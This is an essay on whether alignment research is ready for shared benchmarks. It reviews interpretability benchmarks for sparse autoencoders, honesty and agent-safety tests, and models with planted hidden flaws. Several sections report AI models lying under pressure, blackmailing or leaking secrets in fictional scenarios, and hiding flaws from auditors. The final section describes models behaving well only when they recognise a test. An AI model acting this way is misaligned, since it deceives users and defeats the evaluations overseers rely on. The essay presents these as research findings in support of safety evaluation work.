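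A company can also separate deliberation from testing by first writing down how its model should behave, after whatever debate it thinks necessary, and then testing whether the model complies. Barak lists compliance with such a specification among the measures on which more capable models have improved. People can check compliance with a clear rule without agreeing that the rule is good. But Gabriel's objection still applies to rules like "be helpful without causing harm", because deciding whether a model complied involves much the same value judgements as writing the rule.

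### The case for benchmarks now

Kuhn wrote that a paradigm gains its status by being better than its competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners regard as acute. Some alignment researchers conclude that the field's schools should spend less effort explaining their frameworks to one another and more on finding out which problems the other schools consider important and solving those with their own methods. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar persuaded other electricians in roughly this way. A benchmark built from such problems would give a school a chance to win over people who don't accept its theory.

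This is a stronger argument than simply comparing alignment with AI in the 1980s, when DARPA's contests replaced the question of intelligence with transcription. Alignment researchers could likewise turn to smaller tasks, such as catching planted violations, but they might then leave open whether a model is safe. That question is harder to set aside than the question of intelligence was for speech researchers, since transcription was useful anyway.

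Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue for turning safety goals into measurable proxies that ordinary machine learning researchers can work on. In Fujimura's terms, this would make alignment problems doable. Barak thinks alignment needs many rounds of experiments that turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to people's intentions, and does not believe it is missing one clever idea. Such experiments need measures. Lotfi and colleagues think the field may depend on discoveries nobody can yet specify, so the two sides disagree about what is missing as well as how to test it.

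They also disagree about how much harm delay would do. Lotfi and colleagues argue that if their fears are mistaken, protecting unscored research will have sacrificed only some efficiency, but if they are right, the field may be discarding the research it most needs. This comparison assumes that delay does little harm. Barak points out that companies will keep deploying AI where the stakes are higher, including in AI research itself, and that alignment is not improving fast enough to match. If a benchmark would have led to a working safeguard two years sooner, waiting for a better definition could do much more harm than a loss of efficiency. Neither side estimates how likely its own scenario is, so the asymmetry Lotfi and colleagues describe does not settle the question.

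### What each side would have to show

Opponents of early benchmarks need to show that alignment researchers disagree about particular cases, and not only about definitions. People who define honesty differently might still pick out the same dishonest answers. Researchers could test this by giving members of several schools the same 100 pairs of model responses and asking which response in each pair is better aligned. Agreement by chance has to be taken out:

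*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of pairs on which two judges agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 of 100 pairs and would agree on 50 by chance, *κ* is 0.6. If judges from the same school typically reached 0.6 and judges from different schools only 0.1, the schools would lack a common standard, and a benchmark would impose one school's judgement on the others. If both figures were about 0.6, the schools would disagree mostly about vocabulary, and the "such-that" argument would be much weaker for such cases.

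Supporters of a shared benchmark need to show that its score predicts something other than performance on the benchmark. They could compare models' scores with how the same models behave in ordinary use, where the models have fewer cues that they are being tested. They should repeat the comparison as models improve because, as *Balancing rigor and utility* notes, a proxy that tracks its goal today may stop doing so without anyone noticing. Supporters should also ask rival schools beforehand which results would change their minds, since a school that no result would persuade has not accepted the test.

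A community could start before either side has shown this if it followed Sim's advice to share tasks first and add scores later. The organisers might train a model with a hidden flaw, much as the xfig organisers chose an unfamiliar program, and give teams from different schools a week to look for it. They would learn which methods complement one another and whether the teams describe the flaw in the same terms. The exercise would not show that any method can find a flaw that nobody planted. Somebody would probably publish a ranking of the teams, even if the organisers did not want one.

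## What shared benchmarks have done in alignment research so far

Alignment researchers began building shared benchmarks before they agreed on whether their field was ready for them. The main benchmarks for interpretability, honesty and finding hidden flaws date from 2025 or 2026, so communities have had little time to form around them. But benchmark results have already helped persuade one leading team in mechanistic interpretability to change its plans. Much of the argument in that field is about sparse autoencoders.

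A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does sparse dictionary learning, which means it rebuilds a language model's internal activity from a few patterns, called features, at a time. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept that people recognise, such as baseball or the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Three interpretability benchmarks from 2025

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't count how many an autoencoder has found. Instead, they mostly compared designs by how accurately each rebuilt the model's activity with a given number of features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead. With unlimited features, an autoencoder could rebuild the activity perfectly using one feature at a time and still tell researchers nothing useful.

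Fifteen people working within MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, built SAEBench. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One measure checks whether changing the features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific features together, was slightly worse than its rivals at reconstructing the model's internal activity but did best on five of the eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues refused to combine the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. SAEBench is therefore a formal evaluation that preserves some of the variety of values Koch and Peterson associate with organic evaluation.

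SAEBench mostly compares autoencoders with one another. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark from Stanford, compared them with other ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts from a public list of labels for autoencoder features, and asked each method to make a model work a given concept into its answers. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept (*c*), its relevance to the request (*r*) and its fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

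*score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)*

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. In the detection column below, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: tell the model in words to include the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
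| LoRA: retrain a small added set of parameters | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1: Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means: use the gap between average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Steering with a written instruction worked best by a wide margin. It also beat Wu and colleagues' own method, so they evidently did not design the benchmark to make their method win. They warned that the autoencoders did poorly partly because a program had written the feature labels, many of which were shallow.

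Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, point out that anyone who proposes a benchmark is taking a position on what matters in a field. Their own position is that the main goal is to find the parts of a network that cause its behaviour. One track of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task. For a circuit *C* in a network *N*, they calculate

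*faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))*

Here *m* is how strongly the network prefers one answer to another, and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. If the whole network scores 6, the circuit alone scores 5 and the fully replaced network scores 1, the faithfulness is 0.8. A method does well if even its small circuits have a faithfulness close to 1.

The other track tests claims about where a network stores a concept. Suppose a researcher thinks certain features record whether to carry a one in an addition. While the network adds 17 and 25, the researcher replaces those features' values with the ones from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the claim is right, the network should answer 32 instead of 42. Autoencoder features did no better in this track than single neurons. In one test on school science questions, replacing the neurons thought to hold the answer had the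 predicted effect 82 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for autoencoder features.

MIB has come closest to following Sim's advice. Twenty-three people from about a dozen institutions built it, and it has two public leaderboards with private test data. The BlackboxNLP workshop then used it for a contest. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants made substantial gains in locating concepts by using more flexible, non-linear methods, and did well at finding circuits by combining several techniques. MIB has begun to bring together researchers who want to locate causes inside networks, but it is less useful to those who use interpretability for other purposes.

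### How simple baselines changed one team's plans

Other researchers were comparing autoencoders with simple methods at about the same time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probes, classifiers that read a concept off a network's activity. They expected autoencoders to help in difficult cases, but no combination of methods they built with autoencoders consistently beat the combinations without them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

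Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful intent in 4,046 user prompts, then tested them on 3,850 others that included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. They report that an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A probe that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

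In March 2025 the team stopped prioritizing research on better autoencoders and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. The team wrote that its own results alone would not have changed its plans, and also cited the negative findings on probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench's findings on steering, and a study of removing knowledge from models. AxBench was therefore one of several causes, but the team named it, which is better evidence of influence than most histories of benchmarks provide.

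The team made the same lesson a general policy in December 2025, when it adopted a "pragmatic" approach in which researchers should try simple techniques first. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this way. The field as a whole has hundreds, according to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda, the team's leader. In the interview, Nanda said the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead.

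Kuhn thought that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to take up. The DeepMind team had no new theory of how networks represent concepts when it moved on to other problems, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers trained to deceive. This looks more like engineers dropping a tool that wasn't useful enough than like a scientific revolution. It was also not a victory for a rival school, since Nanda had co-written both SAEBench and the critical study of probing.

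### What the defenders of autoencoders replied

Sam Marks of Anthropic, another co-author of SAEBench, objected to the choice of task. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that cope better with unfamiliar prompts, so the experiment tested an idea about classifiers and did not reveal a flaw in autoencoders. Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people inspect the features and use their understanding to exclude some. For example, if a classifier guesses people's professions partly from their gender, a researcher could remove the gender features without needing any examples labelled by gender. However, Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on that task.

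A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap between autoencoders and ordinary probes still counts against autoencoders. A reader of Google DeepMind's December post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends autoencoders differently. In the tasks where autoencoders lose, researchers already know the concept and want to detect or change it. The paper argues that autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has listed, such as an unsuspected influence that biases a model's answers. AxBench and MIB cannot test this, because AxBench starts from a list of concepts and MIB starts from a hypothesis about what the network stores. An answer key for discoveries is hard to write, so this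 defence fits the critics' worry that benchmarks steer a field towards what it can already score. It would be more convincing if autoencoders discovered more than simple methods in a fair test. Marks reported that in one exercise, where teams looked for a model's hidden goal, an ordinary search of the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) accepted AxBench's scoring but challenged the labels. They matched autoencoder features to the tags that users attach to Stack Exchange posts and kept the best matches. Autoencoders then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Some of the gain probably came from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher on the new labels. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, so LoRA might also have scored higher on the new ones.

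Results from artificial data are less favourable to autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activity from known features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

Researchers have continued to work on autoencoders and to use SAEBench. Chanin (2026), who helped to build SAEBench, calls it "the de-facto standard" in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, but concludes that researchers should stop using two of its measures. In some settings, an autoencoder scored worse on both measures the longer it trained. Scores on one of them also varied a great deal when Chanin tested the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The average score was 0.094, but two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 before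 a single run of each could reliably tell them apart.

The most reliable measure in the audit grew out of the critical study of probing by Kantamneni and colleagues. It was added to SAEBench after publication and uses 113 datasets, while the measure it improves on uses 5. People who worked with a test learned how to make a better one, as happened when Godfrey found mistakes in CppETS. This supports Sim's claim that knowledge and consensus grow together. SAEBench has consolidated researchers who build autoencoders, at least around a common set of measures. But the average rank correlation between those measures was only moderate for very different autoencoders (0.44) and close to zero for similar ones (0.08), so a small gain on one measure shows very little.

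AxBench divided researchers over whether sparse autoencoders deserve so much effort. Jørgensen and Hansen responded with a higher score on the same test, which is how groups with rival methods competed in DARPA's contests. But researchers who value autoencoders for discovery don't accept the test as a way to settle the question.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A larger model may score better on a safety benchmark simply because it is better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called the practice of presenting such gains as safety research "safetywashing", which is also the title of their paper. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit.

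They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. From these they calculated the weighted combination that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores. This gave every model a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. With no ties, it is

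*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

where *n* is the number of models and *d* the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and *ρ* is 0.8.

Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades, correlated with capability at 0.79. Scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, correlated with it at 0.62. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena looked much like additional tests of ability.

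This is unsurprising, because both tests measure how much people like a model's answers, and people like competent answers. The result mattered because developers had described this kind of preference as alignment. Ren and colleagues recommended that makers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation, but noted that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

The 2024 results concern models that are now old, such as Llama 3, but later papers have built on the method. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how researchers report AI capabilities, takes *Safetywashing* as its closest precedent. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the link between safety scores and ability holds for AI agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf. They ran up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on four benchmarks. The table shows four of the 18 models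 that completed the three main benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge: recognises harmless records of an agent's work | InjecAgent: resists instructions planted in its material | AgentHarm: does not complete harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

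Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 and the worst R-Judge score. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent finishes, whether or not it refuses, so a model may look safe because it is incompetent. The official R-Judge score has another flaw. It is the F1 score, which combines two rates: how many unsafe records a model catches, and how many of its warnings are right. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

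*F1 = 2π / (1 + π)*

In R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so this useless program scores 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 real models.

Wang and colleagues found that how closely safety scores track general ability depends on the measure. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, correlated at 0.71 with a version of the R-Judge score that counts safe and unsafe records equally, but only at 0.16 with the ability to recognise harmless records. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail people or leak secrets, models with higher MMLU scores tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The researchers ran each model only once per benchmark, so some of these figures may be unstable. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks in the first seven models disappeared once they had tested 18.

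Safety scores might legitimately be linked to a model's ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people could judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 can help design weapons. On that view, a safety score should sometimes fall as ability rises.

No single benchmark has consolidated this part of the field. Wang and colleagues cite a review that covers 210 safety benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 for agents alone and concludes that the field covers a broad range of risks but lacks mature methods. The variety should please those who feared that one premature benchmark would dominate, and it does little harm as long as nobody reports one score as a model's safety. *Safetywashing* influenced how people check benchmarks more than which benchmark they use, and auditors of benchmarks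 are beginning to look like a community of their own.

### Honesty without accuracy

Six people who worked on *Safetywashing* also helped build a test that tries to avoid the problem. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observe that many supposed tests of honesty only measure whether a model's beliefs are correct. MASK, a joint project with the company Scale AI, first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. For example, private instructions may give the model the facts but encourage it to lie to the user. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief, whether or not that belief is true.

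Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. Many leading models also lied under pressure, even though they did well on tests of truthfulness. MASK's honesty scores were thus separate from general ability, as *Safetywashing* had called for. However, a model that consistently hid its beliefs, both in the neutral questions and under pressure, would pass.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses MASK, a benchmark of more than 1,500 examples, to evaluate a method for making models more honest. MASK has therefore given researchers other than its makers a doable problem. This shows that researchers find the test convenient, but it is weaker evidence that they agree with its definition of honesty. Unlike AxBench, MASK has not visibly consolidated or divided a community.

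### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can also put a flaw into a model and ask others to find it, so that the correct answer is known in advance. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and several co-authors were in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

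They built an AI investigator that could use different sets of tools, and compared how often it found the flaw with each set. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, so here too a method that only talks to the model did well. Flaws that models had learned from invented documents were easier to find than those learned from examples of the behaviour. Further training in resisting investigation made flaws harder still to find. The score therefore depends on how the flaw was planted, and nobody knows which method best imitates a flaw that arises by accident.

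AuditBench suits a divided field fairly well because interpretability researchers can examine a model's internal activity while others question it, and everyone can agree on whether a team found the planted behaviour. So far the case for it rests on a demonstration by its makers, as it did for CppETS at the start. It will count as a shared benchmark in Sim's sense only if rival groups test their own tools on it.

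### When a model recognises the test

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case suggests that a model can score better on a test of behaviour because it recognises the test. If so, rankings can be wrong as well as scores. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share *p* of ordinary cases, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does in a share *q* of test cases. Then

*measured rate = p × (1 − q)*

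Hardt defended benchmarks on the grounds that their rankings hold up even when the scores themselves are misleading, but this defence fails if some models are better than others at spotting tests. For example, a model that would misbehave 4 per cent of the time and never recognises a test has a measured rate of 4 per cent. A model that would misbehave 8 per cent of the time, but recognises three tests out of four and behaves well in those, has a measured rate of 2 per cent, so the benchmark ranks it as safer.

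MASK is exposed to this problem because a model that recognises the pressure as artificial might tell the truth for that reason alone. SAEBench and MIB are much less exposed, since they score researchers' methods rather than a model's behaviour. AuditBench is in between. Its models are trained to hide their flaws, but a naturally flawed model might hide them only when it suspects an audit.

*Balancing rigor and utility* cites the Sonnet 4.5 case as proof that simple tools can reveal behaviour that elaborate methods miss. The tool in that case was activation steering. In AxBench, steering methods mostly did far worse than written instructions. But telling a model not to worry about being tested would probably make it more suspicious, so steering was more useful in this case despite its low scores.
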